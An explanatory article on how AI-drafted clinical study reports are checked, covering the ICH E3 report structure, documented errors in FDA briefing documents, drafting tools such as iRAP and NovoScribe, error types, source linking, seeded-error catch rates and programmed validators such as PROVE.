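# Checking AI-drafted regulatory documents: source verification, seeded-error tests and reviewer catch rates

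## What a clinical study report is and how it is checked

A clinical study report (CSR) is the full account of one clinical trial's design, conduct and results. The company that sponsors the trial writes it for drug regulators, who use it to judge whether a medicine works and what harm it does. Medical writers have long written these reports by hand from statistical tables. Drug companies now also use large language models to write drafts, which programs and people then check against the trial data. An experimenter can measure how well the checkers notice mistakes by putting known errors into a document and counting how many a reviewer finds.

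The layout of a CSR goes back to *Structure and Content of Clinical Study Reports* (1995), a guideline known as E3. The International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), which brought together regulators and industry associations from the European Union, Japan and the United States, wanted companies to be able to send a single core report to every authority. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) still lists the guideline as current in *ICH E3 Structure and content of clinical study reports*, to be read with a later set of questions and answers.

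### What the report contains and who relies on it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the same text under the title *Guideline on Structure and Content of Clinical Study Reports* (1996). It divides a report into sixteen numbered sections. A synopsis, usually no more than three pages long, comes near the front and has to give numerical data as well as text and p-values. Section 9 covers the trial plan, section 10 the patients, section 11 efficacy and section 12 safety, followed by a discussion and overall conclusions. Section 14 holds the summary tables and figures that did not fit in the text. The appendices in section 16 contain the protocol (the trial's governing plan), the documentation of the statistical methods and long patient-by-patient data listings.

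The same result therefore appears in several places. A writer may report the main efficacy finding in the synopsis, section 11 and the conclusions, and all three have to agree with a table in section 14. Under the guideline, a sponsor should also supply enough individual patient data for a regulator to repeat the critical analyses.

Regulatory reviewers "rely heavily" on CSRs, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *How Medical Writing and Regulatory Affairs Professionals Can Embrace and Deploy Generative* (2025), an article by staff of Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk and the software vendor Yseop. Reviewers weigh the whole application when they decide on a drug, but much of the rest of it draws on the CSRs. Writers take results from the CSRs into the clinical summaries, which form the basis of the product label that doctors read. A wrong count of side effects in a CSR can therefore reach the label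 if nobody goes back to the data. A less serious outcome is probably more common, in which a reviewer recomputes a figure, gets a different answer and has to write to the company.

### From patient record to sentence

In the CodeBreaK 200 trial, Amgen compared its lung cancer drug sotorasib with docetaxel, an older chemotherapy. An FDA slide of the main results lists 122 "PFS events" among the 171 patients on sotorasib, or 71%. PFS, or progression-free survival, is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, and either one counts as an event. Any trial goes through much the same steps to arrive at a count like this.

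Radiologists who do not know which drug a patient is taking read each scan and record whether the tumour has grown, and on what date. Data managers put these readings into datasets that follow the Study Data Tabulation Model (SDTM), a standard layout for trial data as collected. From these, programmers derive datasets that follow the Analysis Data Model (ADaM), the standard layout for data that are ready to analyse. In the ADaM data, each patient has one row for progression-free survival, with a length of time and a code showing whether the patient had an event or had none up to the last usable assessment. Statisticians set the rules for assigning that code in the statistical analysis plan, which describes their methods.

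Another program then counts the 122 rows with an event, divides by the 171 patients to get 71.3%, and prints "122 (71)" in a table. The text of a CSR is based on such tables and the accompanying figures and data listings, together called TFLs. The writer then turns the table cell into a sentence, such as "At the data cutoff, 122 of 171 patients (71%) in the sotorasib group had progressed or died."

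Things can go wrong at every handover. Radiologists may disagree about a scan. In CodeBreaK 200, the imaging company re-read discordant scans, and changed readings of 12 of them made an interim result statistically significant, according to FDA's (2023) corrections to a briefing document on sotorasib. A programmer may use data from the wrong date, or a writer may copy a number from the docetaxel column by mistake. Comparing the finished sentence with the table will find only the copying mistake, because the table is then the source (the document or dataset a statement is checked against) and the other problems arose before the table was made.

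### The checks that predate AI

The classic safeguard for the tables is independent or double programming. Two programmers write separate code for the same table from the same specification, without looking at each other's work, and compare the outputs cell by cell. If the outputs differ, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both programmers start from the same datasets and specification and will both reproduce a fault in either. Lu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, list independent programming, manual review and visual inspection of the outputs among the established practices in drug companies. Two of the three work at Daiichi-Sankyo and the third at Bristol Myers Squibb.

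After a document is drafted, it goes through quality control (QC), a line-by-line check against its sources. The writer annotates every statement that contains data with its source, and an independent reviewer compares the two. This is slow, and an article in Applied Clinical Trials describes it as a common bottleneck in submissions. The article recommends putting fewer numbers in the text and referring readers to the validated tables instead, which would leave fewer transcriptions to verify, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

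Meanwhile, a statistician, a physician, a drug-safety specialist and someone from regulatory affairs each read the draft and comment on it. The writer then revises it, and there may be several rounds of this. The last step is sign-off. The title page names the person within the company who is responsible for the report, and an appendix carries the signature of a lead investigator or the sponsor's responsible medical officer. In a survey of five large companies, the process took between 6 and 15 weeks from final TFLs to an approved CSR.

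The comments in those rounds are a different kind of check from QC. A QC reader checks details that a source can settle, such as whether a table cell contains 122, while an expert reviewing the interpretation judges whether the data justify the wording, and competent experts may disagree. FDA had to make both kinds of change to the sotorasib briefing document. It changed the date on which patients could first cross over from docetaxel to sotorasib from March 25 to March 10, 2021, which could be checked against the record. It also made two edits that a QC reader could not have derived from a dataset. It changed a statement that the trial team had violated the imaging rules to say that they had "potentially" violated them, and it removed a remark that investigators were eager to get sotorasib.

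The Applied Clinical Trials article recommends removing most such judgements from CSRs, including remarks that two treatment groups were well balanced, because authoring teams make them inconsistently. That might help, but E3 has headings for efficacy conclusions, safety conclusions and an overall discussion, so some interpretation will stay in the report and an expert will need to read it.

### Errors that got through

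The best public record of mistakes in similar documents comes from FDA's Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee, a panel that advises the agency on cancer drugs. Its members receive briefing documents from FDA and the company before they meet, as FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024) show for one meeting. When someone finds errors in these documents, FDA or the company issues a list of corrections. Lu and colleagues cite five such lists from 2023 and 2024 as evidence that discrepancies survive conventional checking. This evidence is somewhat indirect, because a briefing document is not a CSR, and FDA staff, who wrote several of these documents, do not work under a company's QC procedures. The lists also don't give an error rate, since nobody knows how many errors remain unfound. They do provide real examples of errors made by people who work with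 trial data professionally.

In March 2024 the committee considered imetelstat, a drug for patients whose blood disorder leaves them dependent on transfusions. One table in the briefing document gave the share of patients who had gone 24 weeks without a transfusion. For the placebo group, FDA (2024) printed a 95% confidence interval of 12.6 to 34.2 instead of 0.4 to 11.5. A committee member who relied on the wrong interval would have thought that placebo patients did much better than they did, and that the drug added less. A safety table gave the excess of severe falls in neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) on imetelstat as +6.4 instead of +64. Three other tables had footnotes giving a data cutoff of October 2022 but contained data up to May 2023. Every number in those three tables may have been copied correctly, but from the wrong version of the data.

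FDA (2024) issued 19 corrections to the briefing document for the next day's meeting, which concerned a cell therapy for multiple myeloma. Some of the errors were visible in the document itself. One table listed 529 patients (12%) from Asia instead of 52. Since 52 is 12% of about 430, the whole trial had fewer than 529 patients, and a simple programmed check (a fixed rule run by ordinary code) would have flagged the error.

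Another error in the same document was harder to detect. The document gave the number of patients whose severe lymphopenia (a shortage of another type of white blood cell) had not resolved by day 30 as 6 (3.2%), and FDA changed it to 55 (29.3%). Both percentages are correct for a treated group of 188 patients, so only someone who went back to the patient data could have found the error. One of FDA's corrections may also be wrong. The new entry for encephalopathy, a brain disorder, is 10 patients (10.6%), but 10 out of 188 is 5.3%.

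Companies have had to correct their own documents too. Amgen (2023) revised a hazard ratio for survival, a measure of the relative risk of death in the two groups, from 0.920 to 0.889 after finding a discrepancy in data it had already submitted. The corrected model included 56 docetaxel patients instead of 57. In its *Errata to the Combined FDA and Applicant ODAC Briefing Document* (2024), AstraZeneca noted that two patients who died appeared in both the post-surgery and the later treatment period of a safety table, because the definitions of the periods could overlap. Both companies said the corrections did not change their conclusions. Double programming is unlikely to catch such errors, since two programmers who use the same flawed data or overlapping definitions will get matching results.

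Some errors don't involve arithmetic. In a document on the childhood cancer drug eflornithine, FDA (2023) wrote "or" instead of "and" in the list of treatments that patients had completed before joining the study. It also gave Day 100 instead of Day 200 as the last day they could enrol.

### What changes when a model writes the draft

In a generate-then-check workflow, a model writes the draft, and separate automated and human steps verify it before anyone approves it. All the checks described above can still be used, but the draft no longer has an author who knows the data.

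*The Verification Bottleneck* (AMWA Northern California, 2026) summarises a 2026 conference session with the medical writer Joshua Kim. Kim said that a person who spends weeks writing a CSR learns which endpoints mattered, where the protocol was ambiguous and why certain numbers look odd, while someone who receives a long machine draft has to learn all of this from scratch. Kim added that human writers hedge when they are unsure and reviewers have learned to check those passages more closely, but that language models sound equally confident when they are wrong. These are a practitioner's observations and not measurements.

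QC reviewers never wrote the text they checked, so AI drafting changes little about the line-by-line comparison. But previously, a writer had already been through the tables once and could answer the reviewer's queries. If nobody on the team wrote the document, the check also has to make up for the missing pass through the tables and the lack of a writer to ask.

The check has to find two kinds of error. An error of commission is a wrong or unsupported statement in the text, such as the 529 patients from Asia. An error of omission is the absence of something the source requires. The myeloma briefing document also had an error of this kind, in an appendix that mentioned five subpopulations of patients without listing them. FDA's correction had to add the list. Line-by-line QC is badly suited to finding omissions because the reviewer checks only the sentences already in the text. Somebody has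 to start from the protocol and the tables and check that the text includes what they require.

To learn how good a check is, one needs to know how many errors there were to find, and for a real document nobody does. Hence the planted error (or seeded error), a mistake that an experimenter deliberately inserts at a recorded place. A seeded-error test gives reviewers or software a document with such errors in it and counts how many they find. The catch rate is the share found:

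catch rate = planted errors found ÷ planted errors inserted

Lu and colleagues, for example, put 15 errors into each of their synthetic sets of trial tables. A reviewer who found 9 of the 15 would have a catch rate of 60%. If the same reviewer marked 18 places in all and the other 9 were correct, the precision, which is the share of marked places that are real errors, would be 50%. Both figures are needed because a reviewer who marked every number in the document would catch every wrong number without separating any of them from the correct ones.

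## How AI drafts a report and which errors get in

Merck, known as MSD outside the United States and Canada, drafts CSRs with a web-based tool called iRAP. Novo Nordisk has one called NovoScribe. Both combine a language model with fixed rules or stored text. The public outlines of how they work come from the companies themselves or from firms that sold them software or advice. The order of the steps is fairly clear from these outlines, but most of the detail within each step is missing.

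The main account of iRAP is a case study by the AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore body that promotes the testing of AI systems. Merck (2025) also announced a drafting platform in a press release without naming it. McKinsey, which helped build the platform, says it covers 14 sections of a CSR. iRAP's drafts also have 14 sections, so the two are probably the same tool. NovoScribe appears in two customer stories, one by MongoDB, which supplies its database, and one by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models it uses (*Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude*).

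### From trial tables to a draft

An author using iRAP begins by selecting the protocol and the TFLs for the trial. The tool then parses these files, turning them into data that a program can look up. A typical PDF stores little more than the characters and their positions on the page, so the program has to work out which row and column each number belongs to. A person sees at once that "38 (24.1)" is in the row for nausea and the column for the new drug, but if a heading spans two columns or the table runs on to a second page, the program may assign the number to the wrong treatment group.

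Tables may also use different labels for the same count. One may call a row "any adverse event" and another "patients with at least one event", and a program has to recognise that both rows count the same thing. Lu and colleagues let a language model help with such labels in their checking system but leave all decisions about numbers to ordinary code.

*Using large language models for safety-related table summarization in clinical study reports* (Landman, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 Pfizer contest that provides some evidence on parsing. Six technology companies had to write the safety text of CSRs from tables in HTML and PDF files. They extracted the tables with GPT models, fixed text-matching patterns, or automated tools under human supervision. The results mostly kept the treatment groups separate, with occasional parsing errors. Teams that let a person step in at intermediate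 stages, including parsing, extracted the data much more accurately. Landman and colleagues recommended supplying tables as JSON, a format that labels every value, instead of PDFs. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but the advice still seems sensible. The numbers originally come from datasets, so there is little reason to make a program recover them from a page.

The next step is to match sources to sections. The text on adverse events may need one particular table out of a dozen that differ only in the group of patients or the cutoff date. Merck lists "table mapping" among its platform's functions without explaining who or what makes the match. The process is slightly clearer for a third tool, AutoIND. The software company Weave built it to draft parts of an investigational new drug application (IND), which a company files in the United States before it first tests a drug in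 people. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Amazon's Textract software extracts the contents of the PDFs and how AutoIND sorts them by section and inserts them into the instructions for the model.

NovoScribe relies on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a database for relevant passages and adds them to the model's instructions. The database represents each passage as a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. This works well for finding wording from an earlier report, but it would work poorly for choosing between the interim and final versions of a table, because the titles and row labels are almost identical and only the numbers differ. Neither customer story explains how NovoScribe makes that choice.

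Much of the text in a CSR hardly changes from one trial to the next, so a tool can fill it in by rule. It might copy the objectives from the protocol, or insert the number of patients and the length of treatment into a stock sentence about the design. According to the AI Verify Foundation, iRAP uses "business logic and predefined rules" to extract information from the study data.

Novo Nordisk has taken stored text further by having staff break documents down into common phrases and snippets. A person reads five possible versions of a passage and picks the best, which goes into the database as approved text. NovoScribe then combines the approved text with a particular trial's tables and statistical results, section by section. Tobias Kröpelin, who leads the technical side of this work, told MongoDB that the company needs "deterministic and clear outcomes" and cannot assume that a model does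 the right thing.

This design should reduce some errors. The model writes fewer new sentences for each trial, so it has fewer chances to invent something. If ordinary code inserts the numbers, it will not swap two digits. But the person who picks the best of five versions approves the wording, apparently before the next trial's results are inserted. A snippet that correctly calls a side effect "mild and transient" in one trial may be wrong for a later trial that reuses it.

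The model writes the parts of the report that stored text can't cover, using instructions from iRAP's prompt library. The library is proprietary, but a prompt for the safety section might tell the model to list the three most common adverse events in each treatment group, with counts and percentages. The model generates its response piece by piece, choosing each piece as a likely continuation of the prompt and the text so far. It uses this same process to copy the number 38, rank nausea above headache, or state that one percentage is higher than another. It does no separate calculation unless the developers add one, which is presumably why Landman and colleagues suggested connecting the models to arithmetic modules.

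Finally, the tool assembles the pieces into a draft. iRAP's draft runs from the synopsis through the investigational plan, efficacy and safety to the conclusions, and the author then edits it. If a tool generates the synopsis and the efficacy section separately, the same result may differ between them. Merck lists "validation" among its platform's functions but does not describe in the press release what the platform validates.

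### The kinds of error

Suppose a trial assigns 160 patients to a new drug and 80 to placebo, and 158 patients in the drug group and 79 in the placebo group take at least one dose. In the final safety table, 38 patients on the drug have nausea (24.1%), compared with 9 on placebo (11.4%). Headache affects 30 patients on the drug (19.0%) and 14 on placebo (17.7%). A draft could contain the following errors.

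| Error | Invented example | Step where it is likely to arise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digit | "Nausea occurred in 83 of 158 patients on the drug." | Parsing, or writing from a prompt |
| Wrong table or data cut | "Nausea occurred in 31 of 158 patients on the drug." (The 31 comes from an interim table.) | Matching sources to sections |
| Wrong arm or population | "Nausea occurred in 9 patients on the drug (11.4%)." | Parsing, or writing from a prompt |
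| Wrong denominator | "Nausea occurred in 38 of 160 patients on the drug (23.8%)." (Two of the 160 never took it.) | Matching sources, or writing if the model does the division |
| Reversed direction | "Nausea was less common on the drug than on placebo." | Writing from a prompt |
| False ranking | "Headache was the most common adverse event on the drug." | Writing from a prompt |
| Unsupported interpretation | "Nausea resolved as patients adjusted to the drug." (No table shows how long it lasted.) | Writing from a prompt, or reuse of approved text |
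| Omission | The draft does not mention that three patients on the drug stopped treatment because of liver injury. | Any step |

The steps in the right-hand column are inferred from how such tools work, not from counts of observed errors. The step that causes an error can affect how many sentences are wrong. A model that copies from the wrong column will probably get one sentence wrong, but if the parser has shifted a column, every sentence that draws on the table will be wrong in the same way. Those sentences will agree with each other and with the parsed data, so a checker has to go back to the original table to find the problem.

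People make most of these mistakes too, as FDA's corrections to its briefing documents show. Eser and colleagues list errors in the model-written AutoIND drafts, including a confusion between 7 hours and 11 hours for the onset of an effect, and another between an increase and a decrease. The drafts also described dose-response relationships (effects that grow with the dose) where none existed. In places the model assigned a NOAEL, the highest dose with no observed harmful effect, to experiments done outside a living animal, where the term does not apply.

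The word "hallucination" does not match any row of the table exactly. Many people use it only for invented content. Resaro, the company that tested iRAP, used a wider definition, which the AI Verify Foundation sets out. It covers unsupported insights, wrong sorting or ranking of values, invented protocol or table elements, and the omission of critical information. A tool could therefore have a low hallucination rate under the narrower definition and a much higher one under Resaro's.

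### Error rates in drafts of regulatory documents

The published accounts of iRAP and NovoScribe do not include an error rate. MongoDB reports "significantly reduced error rates" at Novo Nordisk but gives no figure. Merck claims to have reduced errors in CSR drafts by 50% "in categories such as data, messaging, citations, terminology and typography", and McKinsey repeats the claim. Neither gives the number of errors before or after, the number of reports or the method of counting, so the reduction could be from ten errors to five or from 200 to 100. Because the count includes typography, most of the improvement may have been in spelling and punctuation, with little change in the number of wrong results.

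Eser and colleagues published much more about AutoIND. Some work for Weave and others for the drug company Takeda, and the two companies paid for the study. They took two INDs that Takeda had written by hand and submitted in 2021 and 2024, and had AutoIND, using GPT-4-turbo, draft the summaries of laboratory and animal studies again from the original 119 study reports, about 30,000 pages in total. One experienced regulatory writer scored the drafts from 0 to 3 on criteria in seven categories.

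The drafts received 69.58% and 77.85% of the possible points. They scored above 89% for correctness in every part of both applications. Completeness scores were much lower, especially for the toxicology summaries, which scored 32% in one application and 59% in the other. The lowest scores were for emphasis, which fell to 6.7% in one toxicology summary because the draft gave too much space to methods and too little to findings. Thirty-five percent of all the summaries lacked essential details of the study design, such as the number of animals in each group. The required analysis of the dose formulation, which confirms that the animals received the intended dose, was missing every time.

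These scores are percentages of the available points, not error rates. An assessor who rated everything "acceptable" would award 2 points out of 3, or 67%, so a correctness score of 89% does not mean that 11 statements in 100 were wrong. Eser and colleagues conclude that 10–25% of the content needed revision, but this does not follow from their results. The drafts fell short of full marks by about 30% and 22%, and in any case a shortfall in points does not measure how much of the text needed revision.

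Their statement that the drafts had no critical regulatory errors is harder to accept. They defined a critical error in advance as a misrepresentation or omission likely to change how a regulator interprets the data, and gave two examples, an incorrect NOAEL and a missing dose-formulation analysis. The detailed review found NOAELs assigned to experiments that cannot have one, and the dose-formulation analysis missing throughout. The expert panel thought that no single error would necessarily prevent a regulator from accepting the documents, which may be why nobody counted these as critical. But at least the missing analysis seems to fit the study's own definition.

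The assessor also did not score Takeda's hand-written summaries or a person's first draft on the same scale, so the study has no human comparison. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because they come from one assessor and two applications from one company. The gap between correctness and completeness is still large enough to take seriously, at least for this tool and this type of document.

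Patient safety narratives, the short accounts of individual patients' serious adverse events that accompany a CSR, show a similar pattern. In *Leveraging Generative AI for Efficient Patient Safety Narrative Drafting*, a November 2025 conference abstract by Cossio and Pazos, Google's Gemini wrote narratives from 30 published case reports of patients who had side effects on semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity. The average score was 7.5 out of 10. Two of the lowest scores were 6.4 for the clarity of drug administration dates and study group, and 7 for the completeness of basic demographic details. *Enhancing Pharmacovigilance*, from the two researchers' employer, Cytel, attributes the low scores mainly to missing dates and incomplete demographic data, and adds that the source reports were inconsistent. Published case reports often concern patients who were never in a trial, so some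 may have had no study group for the model to find. The scores therefore reflect both the model's omissions and gaps in its sources, and the two can't be separated using the published averages.

Pfizer's contest to draft sections of clinical study reports with AI is now mostly of historical interest, because the most advanced GPT model available to the teams was GPT-3.5. The organisers collected safety tables and text from 72 recent reports. They gave the teams 70% of this material to develop their methods, then released the tables for 22 other reports and allowed 24 hours to write the safety sections. Raters at Pfizer, who did not know which team had written each text, checked whether the tables supported each claim. Factual accuracy varied more between teams than any other measure. Landman and colleagues give the results as scores between 0 and 1, not as errors per report.

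In the contest, a team that trained a small open model, LLaMA 7B, on past reports got better scores on the automated metrics, but the model produced hallucinations and wrong summaries. Several of those metrics compared a draft with the original CSR by counting shared words or numbers. If the CSR said "Nausea was more common on the drug than on placebo" and the draft changed "more" to "less", a metric of this kind would still rate the sentence highly because every other word matches.

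*A sentence level assessment framework for evaluating AI generated study summaries*, a 2026 conference abstract, compares AI summaries of 38 published studies with what experts had written about the same studies for clinical overviews. A clinical overview is the document in which a company interprets its clinical evidence for regulators. Each sentence can earn up to 7 points for relevance, accuracy, completeness and the order of information. Scoring by sentence makes it harder to miss a serious error in a draft that scores well on average.

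Newer models probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4-turbo did, but the evidence for regulatory documents is thin. The closest evidence comes from technical reports on a drug's costs and benefits. In *An end to end LLM pipeline for health economic technical reports* (2026), experts made between 13 and 17 comments on each of the first four AI-written reports. The developers then refined the prompts and used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and the experts made no comments on the next two reports. This is encouraging, but two reports are a small sample, and the developers changed the prompts as well as the model. The experts may also have read the last two reports less carefully, which the developers could have tested by planting errors in them.

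### Why an omission is invisible in the draft

Missing information may well be the larger problem in other fields too. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a 2026 study from patient care, ten physicians gave 147 sets of written comments on AI summaries of medical records. When they reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. These findings from hospital records do not apply directly to CSRs, but the comments, if anything, understate omissions, because the physicians could report only those they noticed.

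Williams (2026) writes in *From Process to Evidence* that a reader of an AI-drafted legal document can look up a made-up court case and find that it doesn't exist, but that nothing on the page shows when a relevant precedent has been left out. Williams concludes that the only way to find the omission is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do, and that reviewing the output cannot be enough even in principle.

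In the invented trial, for example, a draft might report nausea in 38 of 158 patients and headache in 30, give the correct figures for placebo, and omit the three liver injuries. A reviewer could compare every number in the draft with the safety table and find nothing wrong. A good draft for a second trial, with the same nausea and headache results but no liver injuries, could contain exactly the same words. The reviewer therefore can't tell which trial took place from the draft alone, however carefully they read it.

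Williams's point is a little overstated for clinical reporting. A lawyer has to search a huge and growing body of case law, while a CSR draws on a finite set of numbered tables, and E3 lists the headings the report must have. Checking that the text includes what these sources require takes much less work than writing the report again. A physician who knows that similar drugs damage the liver may also notice that the draft never mentions liver damage. But this check relies on outside knowledge, so the physician would not think to look for a side effect that nobody expected.

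Most of the cells in the tables should be left out of the text, because a report that repeated them all would be unreadable. The reviewer therefore has to decide whether each absence is an omission or a reasonable choice, by judging how important the missing fact is. Landman and colleagues concluded in 2024 that models could not yet rank facts by importance and that experts had to do it. The low scores for emphasis in the AutoIND study suggest that GPT-4-turbo still had trouble with this.

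A long draft can still be incomplete. The AutoIND drafts were three to five times as long as documents by expert writers and included recipes for buffer solutions and equipment specifications, but they still lacked required information. A reviewer might easily mistake this detail for thoroughness.

Some omissions should be fairly easy to prevent. If the dose-formulation analysis is missing every time, the prompts probably never asked for it, and the developers can add it as a required field. A checklist can cover anything that every report of a given type must contain. But the people who wrote the checklist would not have known about the three liver injuries, so someone has to find those in the tables.

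## Tracing numbers to their source and recomputing them

A clinical study report draws on hundreds of tables, figures and listings, and a person who checks a draft against them spends much of the time finding the right cell. Software can link each number to the cell it came from, so that the reviewer can go straight there. It can also recompute the number or compare it with other numbers that should agree with it.

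### Source links

A source link points from a number or sentence in the draft to a table cell or a passage in another document. In the invented trial from the previous section, the 38 in "Nausea occurred in 38 of 158 patients on the drug" would link to the cell in the nausea row and drug column of the safety table. A useful link also identifies the version of the table, because the interim safety table has 31 in the same cell.

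A tool can create the links while it writes the draft. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for this called SymGen. It gives GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 labelled data and instructs the model to write the name of a data field wherever it would normally write a value. For the nausea sentence, the model might write "Nausea occurred in DRUG_NAUSEA_COUNT of DRUG_SAFETY_TOTAL patients on the drug." A simple program then replaces each name with the value from the data. The model can't swap two digits because it never writes them. If it makes up a field name, the program prints "undefined", which makes the mistake obvious. But the model can still choose the wrong field from the data.

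This seems to happen rarely. In 20 summaries of basketball games, which draw on long tables of player statistics, three of the researchers judged that more than 99% of the links suited their sentences, for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers also tried taking ordinary text and searching the data for any field with the same value as the number. This picked the right field only 35% of the time for GPT-3.5's summaries and 46% for GPT-4's. Safety tables would probably cause the same trouble, since they contain many small counts and a 2 or a 3 can appear in many different cells.

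If a model has already written ordinary text, a second program has to trace it to its sources afterwards. *TraceBack* (Anvekar, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to do this for answers to questions about tables. It selects the relevant rows and columns, breaks the question into smaller ones, finds the cells that answer each, and matches those cells to phrases in the answer. On two collections of Wikipedia tables, 74% and 90% of the cells it picked were correct, but on tables from airlines' annual reports, only 52% were. When GPT-4o was just given a few examples and asked for the cells, the corresponding figures were 15%, 27% and 2%.

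The airline tables, with their nested headings and specialised terms, are probably the most similar of these to clinical tables. But the 52% depends heavily on the set-up. When Anvekar and colleagues left out the step that removes irrelevant rows and columns, precision rose to 86% on the airline tables but fell on the Wikipedia tables. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

Tracing a claim is harder when it depends on cells whose values don't appear in it. Anvekar and colleagues give the example of an event's duration, which someone has to calculate from its start and end times. In a CSR, "Nausea occurred in 24.1% of patients on the drug" depends on the 38 and the 158, though it contains neither. "Nausea was the most common adverse event" depends on every row in the drug column. A link to the nausea cell alone would be correct, but a reviewer could not use it to check the ranking.

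People also find it hard to choose the right cells. The same researchers rechecked 500 examples from each of the two Wikipedia collections and found error rates of 22% and 55% in the existing links. Many of these links included cells that the answer did not need.

A model that gives the right answer may still cite the wrong cell. *ViTaB-A* (Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on answering questions about tables and, separately, on identifying which cells supported the correct answer when it was supplied. The models answered about half the questions correctly. They identified the supporting cells 34% of the time when the table was an image, 26% when it was formatted text and less than 1% when it was JSON. These models had about 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the most advanced models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a good drafting tool would perform.

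These mistakes may still be relevant to safety tables. With formatted text, the models found the right row 72% of the time but the right column only 30%. The columns of a safety table are usually the treatment groups, so a link to the right row but the wrong column would point to the right side effect in the wrong treatment group.

The JSON result appears to conflict with the advice from Pfizer's contest to supply tables in that format, and with SymGen's successful use of it. One difference is that Alqurnawi and colleagues asked for spreadsheet coordinates such as B3, while SymGen used the field names already in the data. It may well be easier for a model to repeat a meaningful name than to work out a coordinate.

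### What a link proves

A working link shows where a value came from, but not whether that was the right source or whether the sentence around it is true. If a draft reports nausea in 31 of 158 patients and links the 31 to the interim table, the reviewer will find a 31 there even if the value should have come from the final table. A claim that nausea resolved as patients adjusted to the drug could link to the nausea row, which contains nothing about how long the nausea lasted. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe such text as "verifiable but incorrect".

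They also tested whether links help people find errors. They planted errors in the basketball summaries by changing one link to point to a different field whose value was within 2 of the original. The number in the text changed too, so it still matched its link. Sixty people recruited online each read four summaries, two with links and two without, and decided whether each one agreed with the data. The links reduced the average time by 20% and made people 5% more confident in their answers, but people were no more likely to find the errors.

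One possible explanation is that some readers checked that the number matched the linked cell but not that the cell was the right one. The participants weren't clinical reviewers, and with four summaries each, the study could have missed a small benefit. Still, a company should not assume that links will increase the catch rate. Links do save time, which reviewers could use for other checks.

Software can at least confirm that a linked table is the version the company intended. Nam, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation*, describe MedSci Skills, an open-source toolkit for writing medical papers with a language model. For every input and result table, the toolkit stores a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if even one character is altered. A program can recalculate the hash later and report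 any difference. Hashes would not have shown FDA that the footnotes of three imetelstat tables gave the wrong data cutoff, but they would have shown exactly which data files the tables came from, if someone had stored one for each file.

Nam and colleagues then tried to trace the numbers in three papers that the toolkit had written from public datasets. Of 136 numerical claims, 74 (54%) exactly matched a value in one of the stored tables, 48 (35%) matched partly because the text had rounded the value or derived something from it, and 14 (10%) matched nothing. A number without a match can still be correct. An exact match shows only that the number occurs somewhere in the tables, so the claim could still be wrong. The poor results of searching by value in the basketball summaries suggest that the number could easily come from a different cell.

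Links may be more useful for finding omissions if a program follows them in reverse and lists every cell that no sentence refers to. The full list would be too long to read, but a company could decide in advance that some rows always need a mention, such as adverse events that made patients stop treatment. In the invented trial, the program would then flag the row with the three liver injuries, even though nobody expected liver injuries when they wrote the rule.

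### Recomputing a number

Suppose a table shows that 45 of 250 patients responded to a drug, and the draft gives the response rate as 18.8%. A program can check this with two lines of arithmetic:

100 × 45 ÷ 250 = 18.0

100 × 45 ÷ 240 = 18.75, which rounds to 18.8

The draft is wrong, probably because it used 240 as the denominator, perhaps the number of patients who had a scan after starting treatment. The program can look for a group of 240 patients elsewhere in the tables to support this explanation. But 47 out of 250 is also 18.8%, so the program needs the source table to confirm that the count is 45 and the error is in the denominator.

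If the draft had said "45 of 240 patients (18.8%)", the arithmetic would be correct and this check would find nothing. A separate rule has to compare the denominator, 240, with the size of the population that the statistical analysis plan specifies for response rates.

Even the simple check needs some care. One patient out of 80 is 1.25%, which some software rounds to 1.2 and some to 1.3, so the program has to use the same convention as the tables. Recomputing percentages also becomes less sensitive as trials get larger. A count that is off by one changes the percentage by 0.4 points among 250 patients, but by only 0.02 points among 5,000, a difference that will usually disappear in the rounding.

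### How PROVE decides which numbers to compare

Many numbers in a CSR's tables should be related, and the hard part is telling a program which ones. Lu and colleagues built a checker for TFLs called PROVE (Programmatic Reporting and Output Verification Engine). It first extracts the cells from Word-style files, then creates a record for each cell with the value, what the value means and where it came from. The record for nausea in the invented trial would contain the count of 38, the drug group, the safety population and the location of the cell.

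PROVE then connects records that should be consistent with each other. It might connect the 38 to the 158 patients in the denominator, to the number of patients with any adverse event, and to the individual patients in a data listing. The result is a graph in the mathematical sense, a network of labelled values.

To build the graph, the program has to match rows that have different names in different tables. A language model can suggest these matches and look up relevant passages in the protocol or the statistical analysis plan. Fixed rules called validators then check the numbers, and a company can switch off the language model.

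The main types of validator appear below in simplified form, with invented errors.

| Validator | What the code checks | Error it would flag |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | The count divided by the denominator gives the printed percentage. | 45 of 250 patients (18.8%) |
| Denominator | Tables of the same population contain the same number of patients. | 158 patients in one safety table and 160 in another |
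| Total | The categories add up to the total. | 90 men and 66 women among 158 patients |
| Summary statistics | The mean lies between the lowest and highest values. | A mean age of 71 with a range of 34 to 69 |
| Confidence interval | The estimate lies between the two limits. | A hazard ratio of 0.66 with an interval of 0.71 to 0.94 |
| Survival counts | Patients with an event and patients without one add up to everyone in the analysis. | 90 with an event and 66 without among 160 patients |
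| Adverse-event hierarchy | A specific event does not affect more patients than the category it belongs to. | 38 patients with nausea but only 35 with any digestive disorder |
| Agreement across outputs | The same count is identical in related tables and listings. | 12 deaths in a table and 11 in the listing |

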